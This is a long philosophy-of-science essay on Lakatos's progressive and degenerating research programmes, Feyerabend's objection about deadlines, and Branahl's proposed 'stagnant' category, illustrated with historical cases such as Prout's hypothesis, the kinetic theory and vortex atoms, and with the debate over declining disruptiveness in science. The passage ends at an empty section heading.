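Lakatos knew that verdicts on science have practical consequences. In the radio lecture he recalls that the Catholic Church banned Copernicus's theory as pseudoscientific in 1616, and that the Soviet Communist Party did the same to Mendel's genetics in 1949 and had scientists killed. He says that all such judgements rest on some way of telling science from pseudoscience. A research foundation also acts on a verdict when it turns down an application, though the refusal is far less serious than a ban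 or a killing.

### Musgrave's attempt at an answer

Musgrave argued deductively that a methodology should give advice. Lakatos and John Worrall, who later helped to edit Lakatos's papers, denied that a methodology is a source of advice to working scientists. A discussion note, *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), contrasts the two views. It questions each of Musgrave's premises but does not side with Lakatos and Worrall either, and says that defeating Musgrave's argument would be a Pyrrhic victory.

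If Musgrave is right, Lakatos's remarks about editors and funders are no longer an embarrassment, because a methodology ought to contain remarks of that kind. But advice to leave a programme will sometimes be wrong, so anyone who gives it faces the first half of the dilemma.

The problem is less serious if the advice is for a scientific community rather than for each of its members. A community can put most of its effort into progressive programmes and still keep a few people on a degenerating one. Lakatos hints at this in his 1970 paper, where he says that there is something to be said for "at least some people" staying with an old programme as long as they can. Under such a policy no programme has to be abandoned by a fixed date, but the standard still affects how many people work on each one. It doesn't tell us how small a degenerating programme's share of the effort may become, or whether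 it may fall to nothing. If it may, somebody still has to decide when to abandon the programme.

Lakatos left no answer to Feyerabend, and in 1976 Musgrave tried to construct one in a collection of essays in Lakatos's memory. He does not seem to think he settled the matter. In the encyclopedia entry they revised in June 2026, he and Pigden mention the attempt and call the problem "still, very much, an open problem". They let that judgement stand although they knew of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (2025), which is in their bibliography. Frigg, Alexander, Worrall and others edited the book, which grew out of a conference for the centenary of Lakatos's birth.

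### What a third verdict would change

Feyerabend's argument treats waiting as a matter of time. But failed tests count against a programme and years without a test do not, and a simple model shows how much this matters for a deadline. Suppose that a programme is sound with probability *s* to begin with, that a sound programme passes each serious test with probability *q*, and that an unsound one never passes. If the programme has failed *n* independent tests and passed none, then

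P(sound | *n* failures) = *s*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [*s*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *s*]

If *s* is one half and *q* is one fifth, ten failures lower the probability that the programme is sound from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. The formula does not include the number of years, so if an outside obstacle prevents any test for forty years, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

No real programme is as tidy as the model, but the model shows that a sensible deadline would have to count the occasions on which the programme could have succeeded and didn't. A limit in years is a fair substitute only where tests occur at a steady rate.

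A third verdict such as Branahl's "stagnant" could help here. In effect, time during which an outside obstacle prevents testing would not count against a programme. The verdict would not help with programmes that have been tested and failed, for which Feyerabend's question is as hard as it was in 1970.

Feyerabend's dilemma about setting a deadline for degenerating programmes also applies to stagnant ones, even though they are untested. If a programme can count as stagnant indefinitely, scientists never have to abandon it for being stagnant, but under a fifty-year limit they would have to abandon a programme just before the instrument needed to test it was built in the fifty-first year.

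The third category therefore moves the deadline without removing it, but this may be worth doing. Nobody can establish by investigation how many years are too many, but they can sometimes find out what is preventing a test, what it would take to remove the obstacle, and whether theorists have been changing their predictions to keep them beyond the reach of tests. Someone would have to repeat these checks from time to time, because obstacles come and go. That should probably be someone outside the programme, because those who work in it would rather blame the obstacle than their theory.

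## Historical programmes that waited decades for evidence

Anyone who periodically reviews a stalled programme has to judge during the stall whether it has paused or is declining. Scientists have often tried to do this, and for several old programmes we now know who was right.

### One late confirmation

A programme may succeed elsewhere while one of its predictions remains unconfirmed for a very long time. Copernicus's followers predicted stellar parallax, a yearly shift of the nearer stars, which Friedrich Bessel measured in 1838 for the star 61 Cygni. The shift was about a third of a second of arc, the width of a small coin seen from ten kilometres away. But James Bradley, looking for this shift in the 1720s, had already found another yearly movement of the stars, caused by the earth's speed. Newton's programme, which had adopted the idea of a moving earth, had other successes, such as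 predicting the return of Halley's comet.

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the LIGO detectors in the United States first registered one in September 2015. The wave changed the length of their four-kilometre arms by a few thousandths of the width of a proton. General relativity had gained other support during those ninety-nine years. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919, and in the late 1970s they found that two stars were spiralling together at the rate expected if gravitational waves were carrying their energy away.

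Lakatos's standard concerns the time between one confirmed novel fact and the next, anywhere in the programme. People whose programme has had no success at all therefore can't take reassurance from the long waits for parallax and gravitational waves, because those programmes had other successes in the meantime.

### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed in an anonymous paper that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers when hydrogen's is 1. The programme's central idea was that every atom consists of hydrogen atoms. Many elements came close to a whole number, but chlorine, at about 35.5, did not. Lakatos uses the programme as one of his two main illustrations. In his telling, Prout knew about such exceptions and blamed impure samples, so his followers overthrew the accepted methods of purifying chemicals one after another. Lakatos admits in a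 footnote that the real Prout denied there were any exceptions and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36.

Chemists disagreed about the programme for most of the century. In 1860, after careful measurements, Jean Stas concluded that Prout's theory had no foundation. Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac replied at once that Stas's experiments were exact, but that imperfect methods might still explain the differences. In 1886 William Crookes reported that many eminent chemists thought Prout had found a truth that some other effect was hiding. Crookes suspected that certain atomic weights were only averages. He was right, but his theories about how to separate the atoms were false.

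Both sides had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two different pure elements. Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and their colleagues gave this assumption up after 1910. Atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave alike in chemical reactions, and Soddy named such variants isotopes. Chlorine contains about three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, which gives

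(3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5

Even so, Prout was only nearly right. A helium atom weighs about 0.7 per cent less than four hydrogen atoms.

Lakatos concludes that there was never any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. This is too generous, because someone who gave up the hypothesis on the evidence of the time was mistaken but not unreasonable. Chemists had tested it many times, and their figure for chlorine's atomic weight was correct. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell also had a good argument against different kinds of hydrogen. He wrote in 1871 that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, we could separate them, and we cannot. Heavy hydrogen does exist, but it makes up only about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 or 7,000, and Harold Urey did not find it until 1931.

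The rescue also came from outside Prout's programme. Lakatos calls it a side-result of progress in a distant programme and says Prout's followers never dreamt of building centrifuges to separate elements. They kept purifying their samples, which could not have helped. Prout's hypothesis came back in a much altered form, but that hardly counts as a recovery of his programme.

### The kinetic theory of gases

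According to the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules. In 1860 Maxwell deduced from the theory that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density. The result surprised him, but his own experiments confirmed it a few years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* describes the theory's impressive empirical success from 1860 until at least 1885.

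The theory also had a serious anomaly from the start. As Barberousse, in *A case of irrationality?*, points out, Maxwell noticed in 1860 that it conflicted with known measurements of specific heats. A gas takes more heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume. Call the ratio of the two amounts γ. Suppose that a molecule can move in *n* independent ways and that each has an equal share of the energy, as the theory requires. Then

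γ = 1 + 2/*n*

Three of the *n* ways a molecule can move are travel through space, so travel has 3/*n* of the energy, or 3(γ − 1)/2. *Revival of Kinetic Theory by Clausius* gives this share as 0.6315, using a γ of 1.421 for the common gases. That value of γ makes *n* about 4.75, but *n* must be a whole number. Better measurements brought *n* close to five. However, the light that gases give off suggested that their molecules also vibrate, which should have made *n* larger.

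A second difficulty was the direction of time. The laws of mechanics work equally well backwards, but heat does not flow by itself from a cold body to a hot one.

Thermodynamics, a rival approach, described heat with two general laws and made no assumptions about molecules. Alan Chalmers says it made progress on two problems that had troubled the atomists: how to measure the tendency of substances to combine, and why some vapours have unexpected densities. The historian Helge Kragh recounts in *A Sense of Crisis* (2012) that mechanical explanations also came under growing attack from about 1890, and that physicists tried to base their theories on energy, the ether or the electromagnetic field instead.

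Clark's *Atomism versus thermodynamics* (1976) quotes two of the kinetic theory's severest critics in the 1890s. Max Planck thought the theory faced "insurmountable obstacles" and that attempts to develop it had produced no new physical results. Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, thought it did "great harm to science". Planck's complaint is very close to what Lakatos would later call degeneration.

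The evidence that changed their minds came from something visible under any good microscope. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown had watched tiny particles in water jiggle without ever coming to rest. Einstein worked out in 1905 how far molecular collisions should carry such a particle. If *x* is its displacement in one direction after a time *t*, then on average

*x*² = 2*Dt*, with *D* = *RT* / (6π*ηrN*)

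Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *η* the viscosity of the liquid, *r* the particle's radius and *N* the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. An experimenter can measure everything except *N*, and so can calculate *N* by tracking a particle's movement. Jean Perrin began doing this in 1908. According to Chalmers in *Atomism Vindicated?*, Perrin's experiments left no room for serious doubt that molecules exist. Ostwald had conceded the point by 1909. Planck had already used the kinetic theorists' statistical methods in his work on radiation in 1900.

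Nineteenth-century mechanics could not resolve the anomaly in the specific heats. That required quantum theory, which explains why the vibrations take almost no share of the energy at ordinary temperatures. But the kinetic theorists could have tested their theory on Brownian motion from 1860, and did not do so until 1905. People had tried to measure the speed of the particles, which is hopeless because their paths zigzag too finely. They lacked a theory of what to measure instead, and it was the kinetic theorists' job to supply one. Outside obstacles therefore do not explain the whole delay.

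Lakatos's relaxed standard requires a programme to succeed only every now and then. By that standard, the kinetic theory was progressive throughout, despite a gap of about twenty years between successes. Planck correctly recognised the gap but misjudged what would follow it.

### Atoms as rings in a fluid

In January 1867 the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, a box that blew smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858 that a whirling ring in a frictionless fluid can neither form nor disappear. Drawing on both, Thomson told the Royal Society of Edinburgh in February that atoms are such rings in a fluid that fills all space. The hypothesis explained why atoms last for ever. It might also explain why each element emits light of particular colours, since rings can vibrate in definite ways. Thomson suggested that a sodium atom, with its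 double yellow line, might be two rings linked like a chain.

Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, follows this programme to its end around 1898. British physicists admired it greatly, and Albert Michelson, the American who had looked for the ether wind, said that it "ought to be true even if it is not". But nobody could derive the properties of an actual atom from it, and its supporters blamed the difficulty of the mathematics. Tait thought that a full analysis of two colliding rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. In the 1880s the physicist Donald MacAlister asked readers to allow a little time for a theory "still in its infancy", and in 1895 William Hicks argued that no one could test it until the mathematics had advanced.

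The mathematics was hard, and Branahl counts human cognitive capacity among the benign limits that can halt a sound programme, so the vortex theorists had an excuse that his category allows. But their definite results tended to be wrong. A vortex ring slows down when it gains energy, which implied that sound should travel more slowly through a hot gas than through a cold one, when in fact it travels faster. George FitzGerald calculated in 1896 that a ring heavy enough to be a mercury atom would have fourteen times the radius of a hydrogen atom and some 2,800 times the volume, far more than experiments allowed. He responded by proposing thicker rings or worm-shaped vortices.

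Kragh thinks the programme's real weakness was that it could always make such a change. It could in principle account for the weight of a chlorine atom, but it could have accounted for any other weight just as well. He judges that it began to degenerate soon after it was introduced, and says that physicists abandoned it from exhaustion, though nobody ever falsified it. Kelvin's reasons were somewhat more definite. Around 1887 he had come to believe that the rings are unstable, which undermined the permanence that had attracted him to the theory, and he could not derive gravitation or magnetism from it. The electron theory replaced it, and Tait's work on knotted rings survives in pure mathematics.

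### A verdict reversed in thirteen years

In two articles in 1974, Urbach compared two active research programmes on group differences in IQ, one explaining them by environment and the other by genes. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating, a result that did Lakatos's followers little credit. The same journal published a critical discussion, *Progress and Degeneration in the ‘IQ Debate’*, in 1976.

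Flynn found the new evidence largely by accident. In *Searching for Justice* (1999), he recalls looking through IQ test manuals for another purpose in the early 1980s and noticing that people who took both an old and a new version of a test always did better on the old one. Children who averaged 100 by the standard of 1972 averaged 108 by the standard of 1947–48, so American children had gained eight points in about twenty-five years. Seventy-three studies with 7,500 participants showed a gain of fourteen points among white Americans between 1932 and 1978. In 1987 Flynn published data from fourteen countries. The largest gains were on tests designed to depend as little as possible on schooling and culture. Young Dutch men gained about twenty points between 1952 and 1982.

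Genes cannot change that much in a generation. Differences within each generation may still be largely genetic, as Flynn accepts, so a large gap between two groups can be environmental even if heredity explains much of the variation inside each. This removed an important argument for a genetic explanation of group differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and says the discovery put the environmental programme in the lead.

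That is doubtful by Lakatos's own standard, because the programme had not predicted the gains. Both Flynn and Arthur Jensen, the leading hereditarian, had expected almost no gains on the culture-reduced tests. The discovery damaged the hereditarian case more than it confirmed the environmental one. Environmentalists could not say which part of the environment had caused the gains. Flynn himself criticised several candidates, including practice at taking tests, and he doubted that the higher scores meant greater intelligence. Matthews and Turkheimer (2017) add that the effect concerns culture and generations, whereas environmentalists most want to find effects of families.

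In 1974, no outside obstacle was holding back the environmental programme. Some of the evidence was already in print, and several researchers had reported gains but attributed them to a particular group, country or kind of test. The programme would therefore not have counted as stagnant in Branahl's sense, yet it later recovered.

### Could anyone have told a pause from a decline?

Distinguished scientists misjudged which ideas would succeed. Stas, Planck and Ostwald dismissed ideas that later succeeded, while Hicks and MacAlister kept supporting one that failed.

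They can hardly have relied on the form of the arguments, because the defenders of good and bad programmes argued alike. Marignac wrote in 1860 that nobody had proved Prout's law wrong, since faulty methods might explain the differences. In 1898 the American physicist Silas Holman wrote that the vortex theory was not disproved by failing to explain several classes of phenomena. Both statements were correct, but only Marignac was defending something close to the truth.

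Contemporaries were also poor at identifying the obstacle. Prout's followers blamed impurities for discrepancies that were due to isotopes, and nobody in the 1890s could have said that the kinetic theory needed quantum mechanics. "Stagnant" would have been the right word for part of the delay in such cases, but only a historian could have applied it, because nobody at the time knew what was preventing confirmation.

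The two late confirmations were easier to judge. Once astronomers knew roughly how far away the stars are, they could work out how precise an instrument they needed to see the shift. Physicists could likewise calculate how sensitive a gravitational-wave detector had to be. Both calculations were possible because the programmes predicted how large the effect should be. The vortex theory rarely made such predictions and changed when it did, and people could see this at the time. Other signs of trouble inside a programme may also be visible early, but these cases suggest that an inspector would catch only some of the declines.

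As Feyerabend's dilemma suggests, a fixed time limit would not have separated the programmes that eventually succeeded from those that failed either. A limit of thirty years without success would have allowed the kinetic theory to continue and ended the vortex theory at about the time it did end, but it would also have ended Prout's hypothesis long before isotopes were discovered.

### The programmes nobody cites

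Anyone defending a stalled programme can point to atoms or to Copernicus. People remember these cases because they ended well, so they are a poor guide to how often such programmes recover. Suppose that a fraction *R* of stalled programmes recover, that people remember a recovered programme with probability *a*, and that they remember a failed one with probability *b*. Then recoveries make up the following share of the remembered cases:

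*Ra* / [*Ra* + (1 − *R*)*b*]

If one stalled programme in twenty recovers, and people remember 90 per cent of the recoveries but only 5 per cent of the failures, then recoveries make up about 49 per cent of the programmes they remember, and recovery looks about as likely as failure. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones, but the vortex atom suggests that *b*, the fraction of failures remembered, is small. Some of the best physicists in Britain worked on the theory for thirty years, yet Kragh wrote in 2002 that no history covered even most of it. He also mentions Gustav Mie's attempt around 1911 to explain everything as processes in the ether. Few people now recall that grand theory either, and it was no more successful at explaining actual phenomena.

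Lakatos's way of writing history makes the problem worse. He recommends a "rational reconstruction", which tells the story as it should have gone and leaves much of the rest to footnotes. He says Crookes's mistaken theories about separating atoms drop out of the reconstructed history because they anticipated no new fact. A reader of such a history sees the hypothesis that survived but few of the failed attempts to save it.

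The list of recoveries is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out abandoned programmes that would have succeeded if scientists had continued them. Prout's hypothesis might have been one of these if physicists studying radioactivity had not discovered isotopes while working on other questions.

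## The case for a third category

Branahl worries mainly that scientists will abandon programmes that have nothing wrong with them. He thinks Lakatos's two verdicts make this mistake more likely, and that a neutral third verdict would help prevent it. He posted his paper online in April 2024 and revised it that August and again later. The record of the August version lists no journal, and nobody seems to have published a reply.

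### The argument step by step

The argument runs through the whole paper. In short form it is this:

1. The categories "progressive" and "degenerating", as Lakatos left them, are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Some programmes fit neither, and for others nobody can say which of the two applies.
2. Some programmes lack empirical results only because an outside limit prevents anyone from testing them.
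3. Calling such a programme degenerating misjudges it and makes people likely to abandon it too early.
4. So philosophers of science need a neutral category for programmes of this kind.

Taken literally, the claim about the two categories is false, because Lakatos's 1970 definitions put every series of theories into exactly one of them. Branahl is really objecting to the relaxed standard, which requires observation to confirm a programme's predictions only "intermittently". If a programme last succeeded thirty years ago, one philosopher can call it progressive and between successes, while another calls it degenerating. Branahl is right that Lakatos gives no way to settle this. But a vague boundary is different from an overlap or a gap, and placing a third category between the other two does not remove the vagueness, because there are then two boundaries to draw instead of one.

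It is hard to deny that outside limits can hold up a programme, since nobody could have made Halley's comet return sooner. It is less clear that such limits are holding up the programmes Branahl has in mind, most of which are in fundamental physics. *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics*, published in Nautilus, blames theoretical physicists for making a great many wrong predictions and leaving experimenters "poking in the dark", which would make the cause internal. The causes could also be partly external and partly internal, as they were for the kinetic theory of gases.

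"Degenerating" has two senses, and it misjudges an untested programme only in the sense that implies a fault. The risk of early abandonment is a separate claim about how scientists behave. According to Branahl, someone who believes that a programme is degenerating will leave it sooner or later, and its reputation will suffer, while someone who believes that it is stagnant will carry on, or at least pause and help to restore its reputation.

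This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that the word has driven anyone out of a sound programme, and his closing remarks suggest the opposite. He writes that thousands of physicists are spending their lives on programmes that nobody could call progressive by Lakatos's standard. They have stayed even without a new word for such programmes. Lakatos would have let them stay, but his advice to editors and funders was much harsher. The risk of early abandonment is therefore most serious for programmes that need expensive equipment.

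Branahl also asks whether all these physicists, perhaps including the brightest in their field, can be wrong. The vortex atom shows that they can.

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Philosophers could keep Lakatos's two verdicts and add the cause, writing "degenerating, because nobody can test it yet", which would record the same information. The reason for a separate word then has to be practical rather than logical, namely that people who read "degenerating" will not read on to the explanation. This may be a good reason if the readers are busy members of a funding committee.

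### Four filters

Branahl proposes four criteria and applies them in order, like filters. A programme is stagnant only if it passes all of them.

The criterion of pure theorizing separates stagnant programmes from progressive ones. A programme meets it if its theorists are still at work but it has had no empirical success for far longer than the usual gap between successes. Branahl does not count slowing progress as stagnation unless it becomes so slow that it amounts to a standstill.

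Branahl does not say how many years the wait must last. He argues that a fixed number would automatically make any programme that exceeded it count as degenerating, with no further reason given. He comes closest to a figure when he cites Richard Dawid, a philosopher of physics, who wrote in 2019 that theories in fundamental physics now typically remain unsettled for longer than a scientific career. Branahl takes this to mean more than half a century. A fixed number would do less harm in his scheme than in Lakatos's, because a programme that exceeded it would only have to go through the remaining filters.

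The criterion of singularity requires that the programme has no progressive rival. If two programmes address the same problem and one begins to predict new facts successfully, the other falls behind, and Branahl counts it as degenerating, whatever had stalled it. He says he introduced this criterion mainly for technical reasons. It goes beyond Lakatos's 1970 definitions, under which a programme degenerates because of its own record.

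The criterion of benign epistemic limits concerns the cause of the standstill. Branahl distinguishes three causes:

- the programme has finished its work, so that nothing remains to be discovered;
- something inside the programme has gone wrong, for instance because its theorists are trying to solve a problem that is not a real one;
- an outside limit, which the researchers cannot control, prevents any test.

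Only a programme with an outside limit passes the filter. He calls the other two cases malign stagnation and says that people can in principle prevent or cure it. Outside limits include the energies machines can reach, the money a society will spend, and what humans can understand. Some may be permanent, and others may last only for a scientific era. He adds in a footnote that pseudoscience can never pass the filter, because its failures always have an internal cause.

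He draws on an older literature. The historian J. B. Bury wondered in *The Idea of Progress* whether science might one day stop because its instruments had reached the limit of perfection, with much still unknown. In 1969 the biologist Gunther Stent thought that biologists might one day complete their work, whereas physicists could always ask about higher energies and smaller distances but would run into physical, mental and economic limits. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that each new discovery tends to cost more than the last, until a society refuses to pay. These writers make it plausible that outside limits exist, but they were discussing whole sciences, and none of them offers a way to tell whether a limit has stopped a particular programme.

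The criterion of scientific value requires that the remaining problems matter enough for people to keep working seriously on them. It excludes a programme that most scientists have left and that a small group keeps alive. Branahl thinks such a programme still has something degenerating about it, even if it has no rival. He lists three signs of value: a programme's questions are fundamental, they are relevant to society, and new funding is regularly approved.

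### An invented programme

Suppose some astronomers have a theory of how small rocky planets form, and its hard core is the claim that the planets grow out of metal-rich dust. Forty years ago they predicted that every such planet keeps a thin ring of this dust, and they calculated how bright the ring should be. It would be so faint that only a telescope with a mirror 200 metres across could show it, and nobody can afford to build one. In the meantime the theorists have worked out the rings' expected width and colour, so each version of the theory predicts something new, but nobody has confirmed any of the predictions.

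The programme meets the criterion of pure theorizing, because it has forty years of theory and no empirical success. It meets the criterion of singularity as long as no other account of these planets is making successful predictions. The first step in applying the criterion of benign epistemic limits is to check that something remains to be discovered, and something does, since nobody knows whether the rings exist. The second is to look for faults inside the programme. The theorists fixed the brightness of the rings at the start and have not changed it, and anyone can calculate from it how large the mirror must be, so cost seems to be the only obstacle. Finally, astronomers still care how rocky planets form and foundations still pay for the work, so the programme qualifies as stagnant.

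Small changes to the story change the verdict:

| Change to the story | Criterion affected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky observation reveals one of the rings | Pure theorizing | Progressive |
| A rival theory of the same planets predicts a new fact, and observers confirm it | Singularity | Degenerating |
| The theorists made the predicted rings fainter each time telescopes improved | Benign epistemic limits | Degenerating |
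| Astronomers have answered every question the programme raised | Benign epistemic limits | Degenerating |
| Most astronomers lose interest, and the foundations stop paying | Scientific value | Degenerating |

### Three categories and the hard cases

Branahl says that with a third category "an unambiguous classification of research programmes should always be possible". One can write his scheme as a rule. Let *T* mean that a programme meets the criterion of pure theorizing, *S* that it meets the criterion of singularity, *L* that its obstacle is a benign epistemic limit and *V* that it has scientific value. Then a programme is

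- progressive if not *T*;
- stagnant if *T*, *S*, *L* and *V*;
- degenerating if *T*, but not all of *S*, *L* and *V*.

Logically, this rule puts every programme in exactly one category, as Lakatos's definitions did with two categories. But several kinds of programme raise doubts about whether the rule gives sensible answers and whether people can apply it.

Young programmes are hard to classify. Suppose the astronomers made their prediction only two years ago. They have not waited long enough for the programme to meet the criterion of pure theorizing, so it counts as progressive under the rule although it has had no success. If we instead reserve "progressive" for programmes with some success, the young programme fits none of the three categories. The old definitions would have classified it, though harshly, as degenerating.

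It is also strange to call a programme degenerating because it has answered all its questions. Branahl must do this because he wants the three categories to cover every programme, and a finished one is neither making progress nor waiting for a test. A neutral word would suit a finished programme at least as well as it suits the ring programme.

The loss of interest is more damaging to his case. When the foundations stop funding the ring programme, its predictions are as good as before and the telescope is no easier to build. Yet the programme moves from stagnant to degenerating because of other people's decision. The third category was meant to stop us from blaming programmes for obstacles outside them, but under this scheme we would still blame the programme for one.

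Branahl seems to notice part of this problem, because he later widens the criteria. He says a programme can also meet the criterion of singularity if it is one of so many competing programmes that nobody has time to evaluate them, and the criterion of scientific value if other scientists unjustly neglect it. Perhaps both additions are fair to the programmes concerned, but they make the criteria much less definite, because a programme may now pass whether it has no rivals or a great many, and whether it has generous funding or hardly any.

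Some programmes have more than one problem. The kinetic theorists needed quantum mechanics, which they could not have had, but they had also failed to work out what to measure in Brownian motion. Branahl meets the same difficulty in particle physics, where he calls only some branches of a large programme "stagnant" because others may be degenerating. This is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how one divides up the programme, which the four criteria do not settle.

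He also says that any judgement of stagnation is provisional and may become firm only when historians look back. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the promise of an unambiguous classification. The criteria are more useful as questions to ask about a stalled programme, and the answers will often be mixed.

### Branahl's answer to Feyerabend

Feyerabend had argued that Lakatos's standard is too harsh with a time limit and empty without one. Branahl thinks this dilemma depends on having only two verdicts. If a lack of success can only mean degeneration, whoever sets a limit condemns every programme that exceeds it, including those that nobody could have tested. Once there is a neutral verdict, philosophers look for the cause of a long wait. They can then call one programme degenerating and another stagnant after the same number of years and give a reason for the difference, so they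 don't need a time limit.

This deals well with the danger of discarding good programmes, at least where the inquiry finds the true cause. It deals less well with the charge that the standard never implies that anyone should stop. Branahl says that stagnant phases can be long but not endless. Elsewhere he says that stagnation may be permanent, and that the diagnosis encourages researchers to keep going "although progress seems impossible". If the ring programme's telescope is impossible to build at any price and no rival ever appears, scientific value is the only criterion that could end the programme's stagnant status. He phrases this criterion as a question about whether we want to put great effort into findings that may always be out of human reach. Feyerabend was asking nearly the same question, and the criterion leaves the answer to the scientific community.

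In the conclusion to the latest version of the paper, Branahl makes the larger claim that the extended scheme restores the role of Lakatos's methodology as a guide, so that people can judge programmes in the present without waiting for historians. But he also calls the stagnant state "neutral (and thus unevaluable)" there. Learning that a programme is stagnant gives a funder a useful reason not to treat its lack of results as evidence against it, but doesn't help the funder decide whether to fund it.

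### Studies of science as a whole

Besides examples from physics, Branahl cites several large studies suggesting that science in general has become less innovative. He uses them to argue that stagnation may become common in many disciplines, which would make a name for it more useful.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published the best known of these, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", in 2020. They start from a simple relation:

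growth of ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

If ideas grow at the same rate while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) includes the case of Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and his colleagues found that this doubling had come to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5 per cent a year.

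Those numbers show rising costs, but the chips kept improving at a steady rate, so a programme with this record would still be progressive. Branahl sets the study aside for a similar reason. He says that falling productivity across an economy is too general, whereas stagnation affects individual programmes that face fundamental obstacles.

He gives more weight to a 2021 study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes a very large number of papers each year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, the list of the most cited papers hardly changes, and a new paper has little chance of joining it. They attribute this to reviewers and readers falling back on work they already know when they face too many papers, which can leave a good new idea unnoticed.

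If Chu and Evans are right, the standstill comes from how scientists publish and read, which they could in principle change. By Branahl's own criterion, a standstill that people can cure is malign. He compares the mechanism to the conservatism Kuhn described and says it keeps unproductive theories alive longer than necessary. Chu and Evans's study may well describe a real problem, but not the one Branahl's neutral category is for.

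### The dispute over disruptiveness

In a 2023 *Nature* study of almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk concluded that both had become much less disruptive over the decades. Branahl reports that their measure of disruptiveness fell by 90 per cent, and he describes a disruptive paper as one that researchers cite outside its own field.

The measure, called the CD index, has nothing to do with fields. It depends on whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the older work on which it was based. For the papers that appear in, say, the five years after a given paper, let

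- *F* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references;
- *B* be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- *R* be the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Then

CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its references and twelve cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. The maximum of 1 means that every paper citing the new paper cites none of its references. A paper scores below zero, and counts as consolidating, if most of the papers that cite it also cite its references.

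If a paper cites nothing, it has no references for later papers to cite, so *B* and *R* are both zero, and a single citation gives it an index of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that such entries produced most of the reported decline. A bug in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with an index of 1 from the published histogram, although they were still in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline in the average almost disappeared. The decline for patents became much smaller.

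About 4.3 per cent of the papers in the main sample had an index of 1, while most papers score close to zero. The small group with an index of 1 adds about 0.043 to the average, which is typically only about 0.04 for all papers. If that group's share falls over the years, the average must fall too, even if nothing else changes.

Some papers cite nothing, including a few famous ones. To find out how common this is, Holst and colleagues used an open database called SciSciNet, in which 97 per cent of the papers with an index of 1 had no recorded references. They checked the originals of 100 such papers, chosen at random, and found that 93 did cite earlier work, which was missing from the database. They conclude that the falling curve reflects improvements in record-keeping and is little evidence about science.

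Holst and colleagues also questioned one of the 2023 study's checks. In this check, a computer shuffles the citations at random, so that each paper keeps its number of references and citations but the links between papers become meaningless. They found that the average index falls in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it does in the real one. A paper with no references still has none after the shuffling, so the same entries lower both curves.

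The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied a year later in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They accept that the plotting error occurred but say that it affected only two panels of one figure. Their main answer is that a decline remains when they exclude every paper without references. Using SciSciNet, the database their critics prefer, they ranked papers by disruptiveness and found that the average paper dropped by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Measured the same way, the share of women in research teams rose by 13.56 percentile points and team size by 27.96.

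They then reanalysed the original data with Holst and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts separately for papers without references. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers from 1945 to 2010 and by 0.155 for patents from 1980 to 2010. The drop for papers is nearly as large as the difference between an average paper and one that won its author a Nobel prize. Park and colleagues point out that the critics' tables also contain a significant decline, which the critics do not discuss.

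Much of the reply concerns the quality of SciSciNet, which has about three times as many papers without references as the data used in the original study. Park and colleagues matched its entries with other databases and found that about a fifth of the matched entries were not research. These included millions of editorials, letters and obituaries, 456 guides from the *For Dummies* series and several children's books by Dr. Seuss. Such items made up 40 per cent of the sample in 1945 and 8 per cent in 2010, so the share of entries without references would have fallen even if every record had been accurate. Of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the database used for the main result of 2023. Its references were correct for 45 of those 48.

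They answer that shuffling the networks also preserves the number *R*, so the two curves are bound to look alike. When the index leaves *R* out, the real network still shows a decline, while the shuffled ones stay flat.

The reply is convincing about the hand-checked sample, which revealed errors in SciSciNet but very few in the data that mattered most. It also gives good reason to think that disruptiveness has probably declined to some extent. Park and colleagues count nearly a hundred studies that found a decline, some of which compare the words in papers or the products of firms instead of using citations.

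The size of the decline is harder to establish. When most scores are crowded near zero, a very small drop in a paper's score can greatly lower its percentile rank. The figure of 0.082 depends on what else the model controls for. When Holst and colleagues removed the highest-scoring papers from the Web of Science data, the raw average hardly declined over time. That test was blunt, since it also removed any papers that truly deserved the top score, but it shows how much the original result depended on the highest-scoring papers. Anyone who relies on the figure of 90 per cent should now state how the analysis treated papers without references.

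### From a general slowdown to a single programme

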